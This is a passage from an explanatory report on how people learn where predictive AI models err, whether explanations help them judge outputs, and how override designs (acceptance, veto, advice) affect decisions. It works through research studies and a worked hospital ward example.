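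One worker's record shows how this happened. Marvin was wrong about every small circle. After losing money on a small red circle, the worker began to override Marvin on small red circles. She then made several mistakes on small blue ones before she learned to override those too. Only after one more mistake on a small red circle did she conclude that the colour didn't matter. Most of her mistakes came before round 45. Her first rule was too narrow, but a worker can also make one too broad, such as distrusting Marvin on all small shapes, and so reject many correct verdicts.

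Workers earned less when Marvin's errors followed two rules (say, red squares and small circles) than when they followed one, and generally less when the objects had more visible features. Random errors also made learning harder. Workers still improved with time when Marvin was wrong about only 70% or 85% of the objects that fitted the rule and never wrong about the others. But when Marvin was also wrong about 15% of the objects outside the rule, the share of workers who made the best choice stayed near 50%.

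The payoffs may explain part of that last result. Accepting a verdict pays on average only if Marvin is right more than 80% of the time. When Marvin was always right about objects outside the rule, accepting a verdict on one earned 4 cents. When Marvin was wrong about 15% of them, accepting earned an average of 0.85 × 4 − 0.15 × 16 = 1 cent, so even a worker who had learned the rule had little reason to accept.

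The study was also small, with 25 workers per version, and Bansal and colleagues dropped the lowest-scoring quarter to remove people who weren't trying. This would also have removed honest workers who failed to learn, so the results probably overstate how well people learn an error boundary. The results are better evidence about which boundaries are harder to learn. Two equally accurate models can differ in usefulness, and Bansal and colleagues suggest that an organisation may do better with a slightly less accurate model whose errors are easier to predict. *Navigating AI Errors* (2026) still describes comparisons of different error patterns as rare. What users learn can also become outdated, and *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019) is about keeping updates compatible with users' expectations.

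People with a good mental model can sometimes prevent a failure as well as override it. *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (2021) reports a study of simulated battles in which the researchers planted faults in the AI. One version stopped attacking whenever an enemy was in the bottom left quadrant and the player had an odd number of Marines. Players who understood this could lure the enemies out of that corner. Similarly, a nurse who knows that the ward model does worse when vital signs arrive late can enter them on time.

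### Testing what users have learned

A trainer can test users' mental models by asking them to predict which cases the predictive model will get wrong. The cases should be new to the users, who could otherwise answer from memory without understanding the model.

The test should report two figures, the share of the model's errors that the user foresaw and the share of its correct outputs that she trusted, because a single accuracy score can rank users wrongly. Suppose a nurse sees 200 cases, and the model is wrong in 20 of them. If she says every time that the model will be right, she scores 90% without knowing anything about its errors. A colleague who foresees 12 of the 20 errors and wrongly doubts 18 of the 180 correct outputs scores only 87%, although she knows much more. The two figures are 0% and 100% for the first nurse, and 60% and 90% for her colleague.

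Some questions in such a test will be harder than others. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) therefore draws on item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates people's abilities and each question's difficulty from the same answers.

Asking staff whether they trust the model would be easier, but their answers may not match what they do. In an experiment by Altintas and colleagues, some participants faced steady demand for bread (450 to 550 loaves a day) and others faced erratic demand (50 to 950). Those with erratic demand followed the AI more often (48% of rounds compared with 38%) but reported less trust in it afterwards (3.8 compared with 4.8 on a seven-point scale). When outcomes vary this much, good advice often looks bad in hindsight. A good risk score can look wrong for the same reason, because most patients with a 47% chance of getting worse will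 not get worse.

Knowing how a model works is not a substitute for a trial either. In *From Use to Oversight*, 48 people wrote cover letters with an assistant that occasionally suggested ungrammatical text. Those who had read about how the system worked understood it better than those who had read about what it did, but made more grammatical errors in their letters.

### How many practice cases users need

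Suppose the ward model fails in a hidden way in 3% of cases, perhaps because one type of monitor sends it bad readings. A nurse who practises on n random cases has the following chance of seeing at least one such failure:

1 − 0.97ⁿ

With 20 cases, she has a 46% chance of seeing the problem at least once, so she is slightly more likely not to see it during practice. To raise the chance to 95%, she needs 99 cases (ln 0.05 / ln 0.97 = 98.4, rounded up). One failure is rarely enough to reveal a pattern, as the worker with the small circles found. For a 95% chance of seeing at least three failures, she needs 208 cases, which take about seven hours at two minutes each.

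Colleagues can share this work. If 20 nurses each practise on 20 different cases, about 11 of them will not see such a failure, but at least one nurse almost certainly will. Anyone who saw the failure and recognised it can then tell the others at a meeting.

If the developers already know about the fault from shadow operation, they can give users descriptions of how the model performs on particular groups of cases, which *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023) calls behaviour descriptions. They can also choose the practice cases so that every user sees the fault, perhaps by including five examples of it in a set of 20.

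In such a set, 25% of the cases show the fault, more than eight times the true rate, so a nurse who takes the set as typical will reject many correct outputs. Telling her the true rate may not help for long. Yin, Vaughan and Wallach (2019), in *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, tested how a model's stated and observed accuracy affect people's trust in it. According to Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag (2021), in *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars*, the stated accuracy had a significant effect that faded quickly once people had seen the model in use. In experiments on spotting fake reviews, Lai (2022), in *Empowering Humans in Human-AI Decision Making*, likewise found that stating a lower accuracy for the same predictions reduced people's trust only a little.

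It seems safer to tell users which cases the trainers chose and why, and then to give them a second set drawn at random. Twenty random cases will usually contain one example of the fault or none, so the nurse gets a more accurate sense of how rarely she will see it.

### Experiments on training users

Mozannar and colleagues chose practice cases by calculation. They assume that a user facing a new case recalls similar practice cases and applies what she learned from them, either to follow the model or to decide for herself. If she recalls none, they assume she falls back on a habit, such as following the model when she is unsure.

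Formally, each practice case zᵢ has a lesson rᵢ, which is 1 for following the model and 0 for deciding alone. The lesson applies to a new case z if the similarity K(z, zᵢ) between the two cases exceeds a threshold γᵢ. When several lessons apply, the user weights each by its case's similarity to z. If the lesson from a case with similarity 0.9 is to decide alone and the lesson from one with similarity 0.6 is to follow the model, the user decides alone.

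The correct lesson for a case is to leave it to the person or the model, whichever has the lower expected error. Starting with no practice cases, the algorithm repeatedly adds a case and a threshold for how similar other cases must be for its lesson to apply. It chooses the case and threshold that would most reduce the mistakes of a user who learns in the assumed way. The designer can also require that most cases within the threshold have the same correct lesson. As with the rule about small circles, if the threshold is too strict, the user learns only about small red circles, and if it is too loose, she distrusts all small shapes.

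In the training, the user answers each chosen case and finds out whether she and the AI were right. She then sees what similar cases have in common and writes down a lesson in her own words. Mozannar and colleagues tried this with online workers who answered questions about passages of text with an AI's help. According to the paper, about half of those who took the training correctly identified where the AI went wrong and performed better as a result.

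The other half missed the lesson even with specially chosen examples, so a single training session may not be enough. The half who learned the lesson performed better, but the lesson may not be the reason, since workers who pay attention during training probably also pay attention during the test.

The method also needs an estimate of how often users are wrong on each kind of case. A hospital could get this estimate from a visible trial in which staff decide before they see the score. Simpler training may be enough for some purposes. Mozannar and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which seven hand-picked examples made online workers better at detecting the failures of an AI that answered questions about images.

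Lai tested tutorials meant instead to teach people the patterns that a model had found in fake reviews, so that they could spot such reviews themselves. In some tutorials, participants judged a review and then saw the true answer, the model's prediction and an explanation. Others gave participants a list of guidelines taken from scientific papers. Participants then judged new reviews without any help. Average accuracy was higher after every tutorial than without training, but the difference was statistically significant only for the guidelines and the tutorial with randomly chosen examples. Selecting the examples by a more elaborate method brought no clear benefit. This suggests comparing any chosen set of examples with a random one before putting much work into it, though it doesn't contradict Mozannar and colleagues, who chose examples to show where an AI fails.

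Trainers can also start from what users ask. Cai and colleagues (2019) studied 21 pathologists and, according to Mozannar and colleagues, drew up guidelines on what clinicians want to know about an AI before they first work with it. These guidelines help a hospital plan the first session, but giving clinicians the information they want may not improve their decisions.

### When users correct the model

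Visible trials often ask users to report the model's mistakes, which is an easy way to find faults but may also change what users think of the model. In *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust*, Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2020) showed 153 online workers 90 photographs in three rounds. Boxes marked what an AI had supposedly recognised as human faces, but the researchers had prepared the results by hand and made 18 of the 90 wrong.

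All participants said whether each result was correct. One group also had to fix the mistakes by deleting boxes or drawing new ones, and the researchers told them that the system would learn from their corrections. This group rated the system as less accurate and trusted it less than the other participants did, whether its accuracy rose from 70% to 90% over the three rounds, stayed at 80% or fell from 90% to 70%. The effects were modest. Making corrections explained about 3.5% of the variation in accuracy ratings and 5% of the variation in trust. Honeycutt and colleagues suggest that people remember errors better when they have had to fix them.

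The group that made corrections also believed that the system was learning, so disappointment could have produced the same result. Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters*, separated the two explanations. They kept the data from two of the earlier groups and recruited two new ones. For all 107 people, the system's accuracy stayed at 80%. Telling people that the system was learning made no detectable difference. People who made corrections were more likely to think that the system had got worse, but their accuracy ratings were not significantly lower (p = 0.050), and neither was their trust.

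The abstract of the 2026 paper nevertheless says that giving feedback lowered both. Together, the two papers make a small effect on perceived accuracy plausible but leave the effect on trust uncertain. The later experiment reuses data from the earlier one, so it isn't an independent replication.

Two further experiments in the 2026 paper, with 144 online workers and 94 university students, used a model that classified textbook passages as history or computer science and highlighted the five words that had contributed most. One group gave no feedback, a second corrected the model's classifications and rated the highlighted words, and a third did the same and also chose better words. Feedback had no significant effect on perceived accuracy or trust in either experiment. On average, participants thought the model became more accurate over the three rounds, although its accuracy stayed at 80%.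 With the faces, participants had thought accuracy was falling when it was constant.

Honeycutt and colleagues attribute the difference to how subjective the feedback was. People can reasonably disagree about which words matter most, but not about where a face is. They may be right, but participants who corrected a classification were also fixing a plain error, and their opinion of the model did not fall. The experiments also differed in other ways, as Honeycutt and colleagues partly acknowledge. Redrawing boxes takes more effort than changing a label, and the text model showed reasons for its outputs while the face detector did not.

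A hospital should expect its nurses' impressions to drift in a similar way during a visible trial, and should use the logged predictions to judge whether the model is getting better or worse. It can also show the nurses a running count of how often the model was right and how often they were. Altintas and colleagues showed one group of participants something similar, the AI's total profit beside their own, and report that this raised trust in the recommendations. The group followed the AI in 48% of rounds, compared with 45% for people who saw the recommendations with only general information about AI, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Even if a running count does not change how often nurses follow the model, the hospital can use it to see whether they do better without the model.

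## Explanations and whether users understand them

A visible trial lets users see whether a model was right, but not why it produced a particular output. Many developers therefore show an explanation with the prediction. An explanation could show a nurse that an alert depends on a breathing rate she knows is wrong, which would give her a good reason to dismiss it. In many experiments, however, people who saw explanations made no better decisions than people who saw only the model's output.

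### What an explanation can look like

The man in bed 12 has a breathing rate of 28 on his chart, and the screen could explain his alert in several ways. A list of feature contributions would show how much each input, or feature, raised or lowered his score. A counterfactual would describe a change that would have led to a different output, such as "no alert if the breathing rate were below 22". Similar cases would show past patients with records like his and what happened to them. A simple rule, such as "alert if the breathing rate is above 25 and the patient is over 70", would roughly match the model's behaviour. For a model that reads X-rays, a saliency map highlights the regions of the image that most influenced the output.

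Ramachandram, Joshi and colleagues (2025), in *Transparent AI*, distinguish local explanations, which cover one prediction, from global ones, which describe the model as a whole. A ranking of the features that matter most across all patients is a global explanation. People can read some models, such as a short formula, directly. A complex model usually needs a second program to explain it, and that program may describe it wrongly.

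An explanation is faithful if it correctly describes how the model produced its output. Users may misunderstand a faithful explanation, and even those who understand it may not make better decisions. Ramachandram and colleagues cite research in which laypeople's trust depended on how faithful an explanation was, whereas experts' trust depended on how well it matched what they already knew. An experienced nurse might therefore accept an unfaithful explanation because it lists the signs she would have looked for herself.

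### A feature-contribution explanation, step by step

Many risk models add up their inputs on a scale called log-odds. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that number. Suppose a typical patient on the ward has a 10% risk of getting worse. The odds are 0.1 / 0.9, or about 0.11, and the log-odds are −2.2. For the man in bed 12, the model adds 1.2 for his breathing rate and 0.5 for his age:

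−2.2 + 1.2 + 0.5 = −0.5

To turn this back into a probability, the software computes 1 / (1 + e^0.5), which gives 38%.

A nurse can't read the contributions as percentage points. The 1.2 for breathing rate raises the risk from 10% to 27% when added to the baseline alone, but it would raise the risk from 50% to 77% for a patient already at 50%.

In this model the contributions are the terms of the sum. In most machine-learning models the effect of one input depends on the others, so the software has to divide a joint effect between them. *An Explainable Decision Support System for Predictive Process Analytics* (Galanti, de Leoni and colleagues, 2022) does this with Shapley values, a method from game theory. It applies them in a commercial tool that predicts how a company's running processes will turn out. An input's Shapley value is the average change it makes to the output over all the orders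 in which the inputs could be added.

Suppose a second ward model adds 0.8 for the man's breathing rate alone, 0.1 for his age alone and 1.7 for both together. If breathing rate comes first, it adds 0.8 and age then adds 0.9. If age comes first, it adds 0.1 and breathing rate then adds 1.6. The averages are 1.2 for breathing rate and 0.5 for age, so the nurse sees the same explanation as before.

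The two models still behave differently. If someone mistyped the 28 and the true rate is normal, the first model gives −2.2 + 0.5 = −1.7, or a 15% risk, and the second gives −2.2 + 0.1 = −2.1, or 11%. Both explanations are correct by their own definition, but the nurse cannot tell from the contributions which figure is right.

A missing input causes a more serious problem. Suppose the first model also uses a blood test for lactate, which can build up when the body's tissues lack oxygen, and adds 0.5 for each unit above 2. The man's true level is 5, which would add 1.5 and raise his risk to 73%. But the laboratory has not sent the result, and the software stores a missing result as zero, so the test adds nothing and the screen still shows 38%.

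A normal result would also have added nothing, so the explanation looks the same whether the result is normal or missing. The explanation is faithful, because the model did add nothing for lactate. To notice the fault, the nurse would have to know that the model uses lactate, that the software turns a missing result into zero and that this patient's result is still outstanding. A list of contributions shows her only the first of these, and only if it includes inputs that contributed nothing. Seeing "lactate: no result" beside the score would help her more.

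### Four tests of understanding

Many regulations call for transparency, but Ramachandram and colleagues note that few define what counts as a sufficient explanation. An organisation therefore has to decide for itself what its users should be able to do.

| Test | Question for a nurse on the example ward |
|---|---|
| Predict the output | Will the model raise an alert for this patient? |
| Predict the effect of a changed input | Would the alert disappear if his breathing rate were 18? |
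| Spot a wrong output | Which of these 20 scores should you doubt? |
| Decide better | Do you respond to the right patients more often with the explanation than with the score alone? |

People who do well on one test can do badly on another. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) showed this in four experiments with 3,800 online participants, who estimated the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. Some saw the model's formula, which in its simplest version used only the number of bathrooms ($350,000 each) and the floor area ($1,000 per square foot). Others saw only the predicted price. A more complicated version used eight features. The researchers made both versions predict the same prices for nearly all the apartments, so any difference in behaviour came from how they presented the model.

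In the first experiment, people who saw the two-feature formula were the best at guessing what the model would predict, but they made no better use of its predictions. On ordinary apartments, every group with a model would have done better, on average, by copying the model's price than by adjusting it. People who saw the two-feature formula followed their model no more closely than those who saw an eight-feature model without its formula.

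The last apartment was invented and had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model priced it much too high because it added $350,000 for each bathroom. People who could see this figure in the model's formula corrected the price less than people who saw no formula. A second experiment with prices scaled down to the American median gave the same result.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the extra numbers distracted people from the odd layout. In their third experiment, participants estimated every price before they saw the model, and those who then saw the formula corrected the model's errors about as well as those who didn't. In the fourth, some participants saw a message that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. The formula again made people worse at correcting the price if they didn't see the message. People who saw the message corrected the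 price more whether or not they had the formula, and the difference between those two groups was not significant.

This supports the "no result" label for the missing blood test. But the message in the experiment named the exact feature that misled the model, and a hospital can't write such a message for a fault it hasn't found. It can still have the software flag missing values, and values outside the range in the model's training data, without knowing in advance which will cause an error.

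Explanations don't always help people predict a model's output. Smith-Renner, Fan and colleagues (2020), in *No Explainability without Accountability*, list earlier studies in which explanations helped people predict the behaviour of models for apartment prices and for customising software menus, but not of a system that answers questions about images.

Some studies check only whether people can read the explanation. Galanti and colleagues gave 20 users 18 tasks with the explanations in their tool and concluded that users could understand them. This is worth checking first, but a nurse could read "breathing rate +1.2" correctly and still fail all four tests in the table.

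### Why asking users is not enough

Asking people whether they understand an explanation is much easier than testing them. Chu, Roy and Andreas (2020), in *Are Visual Explanations Useful?*, found that people will rate an explanation as reasonable even when it has nothing to do with the model. They asked 1,058 online workers to guess people's ages from photographs. Most groups saw a prediction, always from the same good model, and some also saw a saliency map. The map came from that model, came from a different model that had learned to rely on the background, or consisted of random blobs near the edge of the picture.

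| Help | Average error (years) | Rating of the explanation (out of 7) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.0 | |
| Prediction | 8.4 | |
| Prediction and the model's own map | 8.0 | 5.37 |
| Prediction and the other model's map | 8.5 | 5.05 |
| Prediction and a random map | 8.7 | 4.71 |
| Prediction from an AI named Pat, with a picture | 8.0 | |

The model alone had an average error of 8.5 years. Seeing its predictions helped people, but none of the maps produced a significant further improvement, and the name and picture did as well as the genuine map. Chu and colleagues had planned the experiment to detect a difference of one year, so they could not confirm whether the genuine map reduced the error by a few months.

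The random maps did not significantly reduce people's reliance on the predictions either. Some participants noticed that the maps highlighted the wrong places. One wrote that the model "did a poor job recognizing face or features" but accepted the predicted ages because they sounded mostly right. That is sensible when the model is good, but it means that a strange explanation may not warn people about a bad model.

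Other studies have found a similar gap between what people report and how well they decide. Chen and Talwalkar (2023), in *Are model explanations useful in practice?*, describe an experiment on matching scientific papers to reviewers. Most participants who saw highlights from popular explanation methods believed the highlights helped, but they made worse decisions than people who saw only the model's score.

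In medicine, some of the evidence comes from surveys of this kind. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* rated only eight studies, 15.7% of those it assessed, as having a low risk of bias. One of the eight was a survey in which 97 clinicians rated saliency maps as highly understandable, but it did not measure their decisions. Another randomly assigned 118 people to see one of three kinds of explanation, and those who saw counterfactual images reported more understanding, trust and satisfaction than the others. The participants were not clinicians, so this result may not apply in hospitals.

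### Experiments on decisions

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) argue in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that the early experiments in which explanations seemed to improve decisions shared a weakness: the AI was more accurate than the people it advised. In one experiment, people spotted fake hotel reviews with 51% accuracy on their own and 75% with the AI, but the AI alone scored 87%. With such an AI, anything that persuades people to agree with it more often will raise their accuracy, whether or not they understand its explanations.

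Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally good. They recruited 1,626 online workers to judge whether beer and book reviews were positive, or to answer questions from an American law-school entrance test. Everyone with AI help saw the AI's recommendation and confidence, and some also saw an explanation, which for the reviews was a set of highlighted phrases.

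On the beer reviews, the AI was right 84% of the time and people working alone 82%. People who saw the AI's recommendation and confidence reached 89%, and those who also saw the phrases behind its answer reached 88%. Explanations gave no significant benefit on any of the three tasks. For the beer reviews and the law-school questions, explanations of the AI's answer tended to raise people's accuracy when the AI was right and lower it when the AI was wrong.

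Average accuracy can hide such an effect. If an AI is right 84% of the time, an explanation can raise users' accuracy by one point on correct outputs and lower it by about five points on wrong ones without changing the average. A hospital therefore needs separate figures for correct and wrong outputs, as it does when testing users' mental models.

Bansal and colleagues also tested highlights chosen by a person, and accuracy did not improve significantly, so the quality of the explanations was not the main problem. They then showed the case for the second most likely answer whenever the AI was unsure. People agreed with the AI less often in those cases, as intended, but their overall accuracy stayed about the same. Doubting a recommendation helps only if the person can find the right answer without it. People who saw the hand-made version of these explanations were more likely to say that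 the AI had helped them than people who saw only its confidence (70% compared with 57% for the beer reviews), but they were no more accurate.

Clinicians have more knowledge to help them spot a bad reason. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a randomised experiment that tested whether they notice one. The researchers gave 457 hospital clinicians in 13 American states written cases of patients with sudden breathing failure, including chest X-rays, and asked them whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. Without AI, the clinicians were right 73% of the time. A normal model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 points when it also showed saliency maps.

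The researchers also used deliberately biased models. The saliency maps showed these models relying on irrelevant information, such as low bone density in patients over 80, so a clinician who understood the map had good reason to reject the output. Accuracy still fell by 11.3 points without the maps and 9.1 points with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The data are compatible with a benefit from the maps of up to about 7 points, but even that would not have offset the loss of accuracy caused by the biased models.

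*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* reports a study of 35 neurosurgeons, whose accuracy on 25 brain scans rose from 82.5% to 87.7% when they saw an AI's prediction. Adding a saliency map raised it to 88.5%, which was not a significant further gain. The surgeons went through the conditions in sequence, so the small extra gain might also have come from seeing the scans again.

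The results were no better when people were doing their normal job. Chen and Talwalkar worked with analysts at Feedzai, a payment fraud detection company, using real past transactions with known outcomes. The analysts saw the model's score either alone or with feature contributions from LIME, SHAP or Tree Interpreter, three popular explanation programs. None of the programs improved the analysts' decisions.

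### When explanations help

Explanations can be useful when people reject good advice. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports a benefit from explanations in diagnosing throat infections remotely. All the advice in the study was correct, so it shows that explanations can lead people to accept good advice, but not whether they would help anyone reject bad advice. A hospital might still want explanations if shadow operation has shown that its model is accurate but nurses ignore it in a visible trial. It should then expect the nurses to follow more of the wrong alerts as well.

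A more promising approach is to show people what they need to check an answer quickly. In the paper-matching experiment, Chen, Talwalkar and their colleagues also tried highlighting the passages in a candidate's profile that resembled the submitted paper. In one example, the one detail that identified the correct match was a passage about rising river levels. The new method made it visible, but the popular methods failed to highlight it clearly. People with the new highlights did better than those with the usual explanations or only the model's score.

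These highlights point to evidence in the case, which the user can judge without knowing how the model works, rather than explaining the model. The experiment used stand-in participants and a simplified task, so the result still needs testing with people who assign real reviewers. It is consistent with the apartment experiments, in which a message about the unusual layout helped people more than the model's formula did.

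On the ward, the equivalent would be to show the man's last three breathing rates, with the time of each entry, beside the alert. If they are 17, 18 and 28, the nurse can suspect a typing mistake and count his breaths for a minute. Working through forty feature contributions would take her longer than examining him, and she still wouldn't know whether the 28 was right.

Explanations may also help users repair a model, which is a different task from deciding a case. In *EXMOS*, Bhattacharya, Stumpf and colleagues (2024) gave 70 people with experience of caring for diabetes patients 15 minutes to improve a model that predicts diabetes. Participants could remove inputs, exclude extreme values or let the software correct problems in the training data, and then retrain the model. The data came from 768 patients and contained abnormally many zeros. For a measurement such as blood pressure, a zero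 can only be a missing or mistaken reading, the same fault as in the blood-test example.

One group saw explanations of the model, such as its most important risk factors. Another saw explanations of the training data, including warnings about extreme values and poor quality. A third saw both. In the third group, 88.8% raised the model's accuracy, and the group's final models were significantly more accurate than those of either other group. Yet all three groups did equally well on a test of how the system worked and gave similar ratings for trust and for their own understanding. The combined explanations seem to have helped people find useful changes without measurably improving their understanding of the system.

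The study had no group without explanations, so it cannot show that explanations are better than none. Bhattacharya and colleagues excluded 22 of the 92 recruits for leaving tasks or questions unfinished, which left 18 people in the group that saw both kinds of explanation and 25 and 27 in the others. The smallest group also found the task more demanding, so its weaker participants may have been more likely to give up. Participants could try many changes and keep the version with the highest accuracy on the screen, and this accuracy may overstate how well that version would do on new patients.

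Of 30 other participants interviewed, 16 found explanations of the model alone insufficient, partly because they preferred their own knowledge of which risk factors matter. One of them saw the accuracy rise after a change and said, "I don't understand why the accuracy is higher."

Smith-Renner and colleagues describe an earlier system, EluciDebug, that sorted text and showed which words had influenced the sorting. Users could also specify which words should matter, and they understood and corrected the system's mistakes better than people with an ordinary version. The ordinary version had neither feature, so the comparison doesn't show which one made the difference.

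Smith-Renner and colleagues ran experiments, with 180 people each, using a model that sorted emails into hockey and baseball. When the model was right only about 75% of the time, people who saw explanations but couldn't correct it were especially frustrated. Participants generally expected the model to improve over time even if they had given it no feedback. A visible trial that shows nurses why the model made a mistake should therefore also let them report the mistake and tell them whether the report will change the model.

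### Whether practice changes the result

Some participants in these experiments had a fair amount of practice with the explanations, so inexperience may not fully account for the results. In the first apartment experiment, participants worked through ten practice apartments and learned the true price of each, but seeing the formula still made them worse at correcting the model's price for the last apartment. The people who judged beer and book reviews found out after each of 50 reviews whether they had been right, and explanations still brought no significant benefit.

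Neither experiment compared people with and without practice, so practice may have had benefits that went undetected. The practice apartments were all ordinary, so nobody could learn from them that the model overpriced extra bathrooms. On the book reviews, however, most of the AI's mistakes were easy to see. When the AI was wrong about these reviews, explanations of its answer raised accuracy by 5%, the opposite of their effect on the beer reviews. Bansal and colleagues suggest that people who had seen obvious mistakes learned to rely on the AI less.

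The participants who guessed ages had only a short guide to reading the maps, and Chu and colleagues accept that thorough training might have changed the results. They also cite earlier work on a different task, in which training people to read highlighted explanations did not improve their performance when they could also see the model's predictions. Some evidence does support practice with the predictions alone, as in the visible trials described earlier.

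Even specialists need some instruction. *From Human Explanation to Model Interpretability* (2021) reports interviews with ten machine-learning practitioners who used an explanation tool on a practical task. Most could answer questions with it, but they struggled with ideas such as the prior probability of each outcome, which corresponds to the baseline of −2.2 in the ward example. The paper argues that every such tool should come with a well-designed tutorial. A hospital therefore can't assume that a nurse will understand the baseline from a label on the screen.

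Before a model goes live, a hospital can test its explanations on staff by replaying past cases. The hospital would randomly assign nurses to see the score alone or the score with the explanation, give both groups the same practice, and include cases with wrong outputs and missing inputs. It could also plant some false explanations to see whether anyone notices. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* describes such a check, in which researchers shuffled the feature contributions in 10 cases without telling the clinicians.

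Staff time limits what one hospital can learn from this test. Suppose 20 nurses, in two groups of ten, each judge 40 cases, 8 of which have a wrong output. Each group then judges 80 wrong outputs, and the margin of error on the difference between the groups is about 15 percentage points, or more if nurses vary a lot in skill. The test could detect serious harm from an explanation, but it would probably miss an effect as small as most of those in the experiments above.

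The hospital can at least avoid spending that time on explanations that contain nothing useful. Chen and Talwalkar describe training a second model to make the decision using only the information a user would see, with and without the explanation. If the explanation doesn't help this model, it may not contain anything that would help a person. At Feedzai, the method gave the same negative result as the study with real analysts. The method can't replace that study, because it measures the information on the screen and not how a busy person interprets it.

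## Accepting or overriding a single prediction

Explanations give users only limited help in telling correct outputs from wrong ones, so an organisation has to decide what happens when a user disagrees with the model or doesn't respond to it. An override is a user's decision to go against the model's output in a single case. It can save a patient when the output is wrong, or dismiss a correct warning.

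### What happens if the user does nothing

Suppose the ward model raises an alert for the man in bed 12 while his nurse is busy with another patient, and she doesn't look at the screen for half an hour. In an acceptance design, the rapid response team comes only if she confirms the alert. In a veto design, the software calls the team after five minutes unless she cancels. In an advice design, the score appears on the screen but triggers no action, and the nurse decides what to do as she would for any other patient.

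| Design | If the user does nothing | Likely errors when users are busy |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance | The proposed action does not happen | Missed patients |
| Veto | The proposed action happens | Needless calls |
| Advice | The output triggers nothing, and the decision is still the user's to make | The same as without the model |

Engineers have drawn this distinction since at least 1978, when Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank published a scale of levels of automation for remotely controlled undersea machines. The scale runs from a person doing the work to the computer acting alone. Between these are separate levels for a computer that acts only if a person approves and one that acts unless a person stops it in time.

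Real tools often mix the designs. Allegheny County's child-welfare scores are mostly advice, but a call worker needs a supervisor's approval to override the "mandatory screen-in" label.

A recommendation can also influence people beyond the information it contains. Judges in Kentucky already had an algorithm's predictions of how risky each defendant was. According to the Minneapolis Fed's *Who decides?*, adding a recommendation about bail changed their decisions even when the predictions stayed the same. The economist Albright, who studied the change, argues that recommendations alter the incentives of the people who receive them. For instance, a judge who follows a tool's recommendation to release someone may expect less blame if the release goes badly. Because judges differed in how closely they followed the recommendations, those for lenient bail widened the gap between Black and white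 defendants with identical risk scores.

### When an override pays

The example ward has 170 alerts, of which 80 are real. Suppose that missing a deteriorating patient costs as much as answering ten false alerts, and count the cost of answering one false alert as one unit. If a nurse dismisses n alerts and r of them are real, she saves one unit on each false alert and loses ten on each real one:

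gain = (n − r) − 10r = n − 11r

Dismissing alerts therefore pays only if fewer than 1 in 11 of the dismissed alerts are real.

| Alerts dismissed | Of these, real | Gain or loss in units |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 5 | +5 |
| 60 | 10 | −50 |
| 60 | 28 (dismissed at random) | −248 |

The nurse in the middle row shows some skill, since only 17% of the alerts she dismisses are real, compared with 47% of all alerts. But the ward would still be better off if she answered every alert.

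The nurse can use the same figures to work out how strong her reasons for dismissing an alert need to be. The ward has 80 real alerts for every 90 false ones, and dismissal is worthwhile only when there is less than one real alert for every ten false ones. She therefore needs evidence that is about nine times as common among false alerts as among real ones. Finding that someone mistyped the man's breathing rate, and that he is sitting up and chatting, could well be strong enough. A general feeling that the model raises too many alerts is not evidence about this patient, because it applies equally to the real alerts.

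A user needs weaker evidence to override an alert when more of the model's alerts are false. In Edelson and colleagues' comparison of warning scores, about 19% of patients with an eCART alert at the moderate threshold deteriorated. If both kinds of error are weighted as before, a nurse could dismiss one of those alerts on evidence that is only about 2.3 times as common with false alerts as with true ones.

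Users can also override the model by acting without an alert. Of the 830 patients without an alert, 20 will deteriorate. Calling the team for one of these patients is worthwhile if the patient's chance of deteriorating is above 1 in 11, so to justify a call the nurse needs to see a sign that is about four times as common among patients who deteriorate as among those who don't.

The losses from needless visits and missed patients also help to choose between an acceptance and a veto design. Suppose nobody responds to 30 typical alerts, of which 14 are real and 16 false. A veto design sends the team to all 30 patients and loses 16 units, one for each needless visit. An acceptance design sends the team to none and loses 140, ten for each missed patient. But if the alert triggered a risky treatment, and giving it needlessly were as harmful as missing a patient, the veto design would do more harm,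 because it would treat 16 patients needlessly while the acceptance design would miss 14.

The ratio of ten to one is a judgement, and people can disagree about it. A nurse who thinks that missing a patient is less than ten times as bad as a false alarm will dismiss more alerts, even if she agrees with the model about every patient's risk. A high override rate can therefore reflect different priorities as well as different predictions, and a study of override quality has to separate the two.

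### The faulty child-welfare score

The fault in Allegheny County's tool, described earlier, showed how people override a model that is wrong. Some database queries wrongly returned zero for counts and yes-or-no items, as with the missing blood test in the ward example. Most displayed scores were still correct or nearly so, and nobody had warned the call workers about the fault.

The workers did take the tool into account. De-Arteaga and colleagues found that, after its introduction, the share of reports they screened in rose from 58% to 71% among those that the correctly calculated model would have labelled mandatory. The share of all reports screened in stayed at around 45%, probably because the county investigates as many reports as it has staff for.

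The workers were best at catching scores that were too low. Among reports that should have had the mandatory label, they screened in about the same share whatever score they saw, even when the displayed placement score was more than 12 points too low on the 20-point scale. The results of the investigations supported these choices. After investigating reports with displayed scores of 11 to 15, the county offered services to the family in more than half of the cases where the score was too low, compared with 15% of the others.

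In a later paper on the same fault, De-Arteaga and colleagues compared 12,680 reports from before the tool's introduction with 10,946 from after it, using a regression that accounted for the month, the worker and the type of allegation. They confirmed that workers were more likely to investigate when the displayed score was too low, and that these investigations more often led to services or a reopened case.

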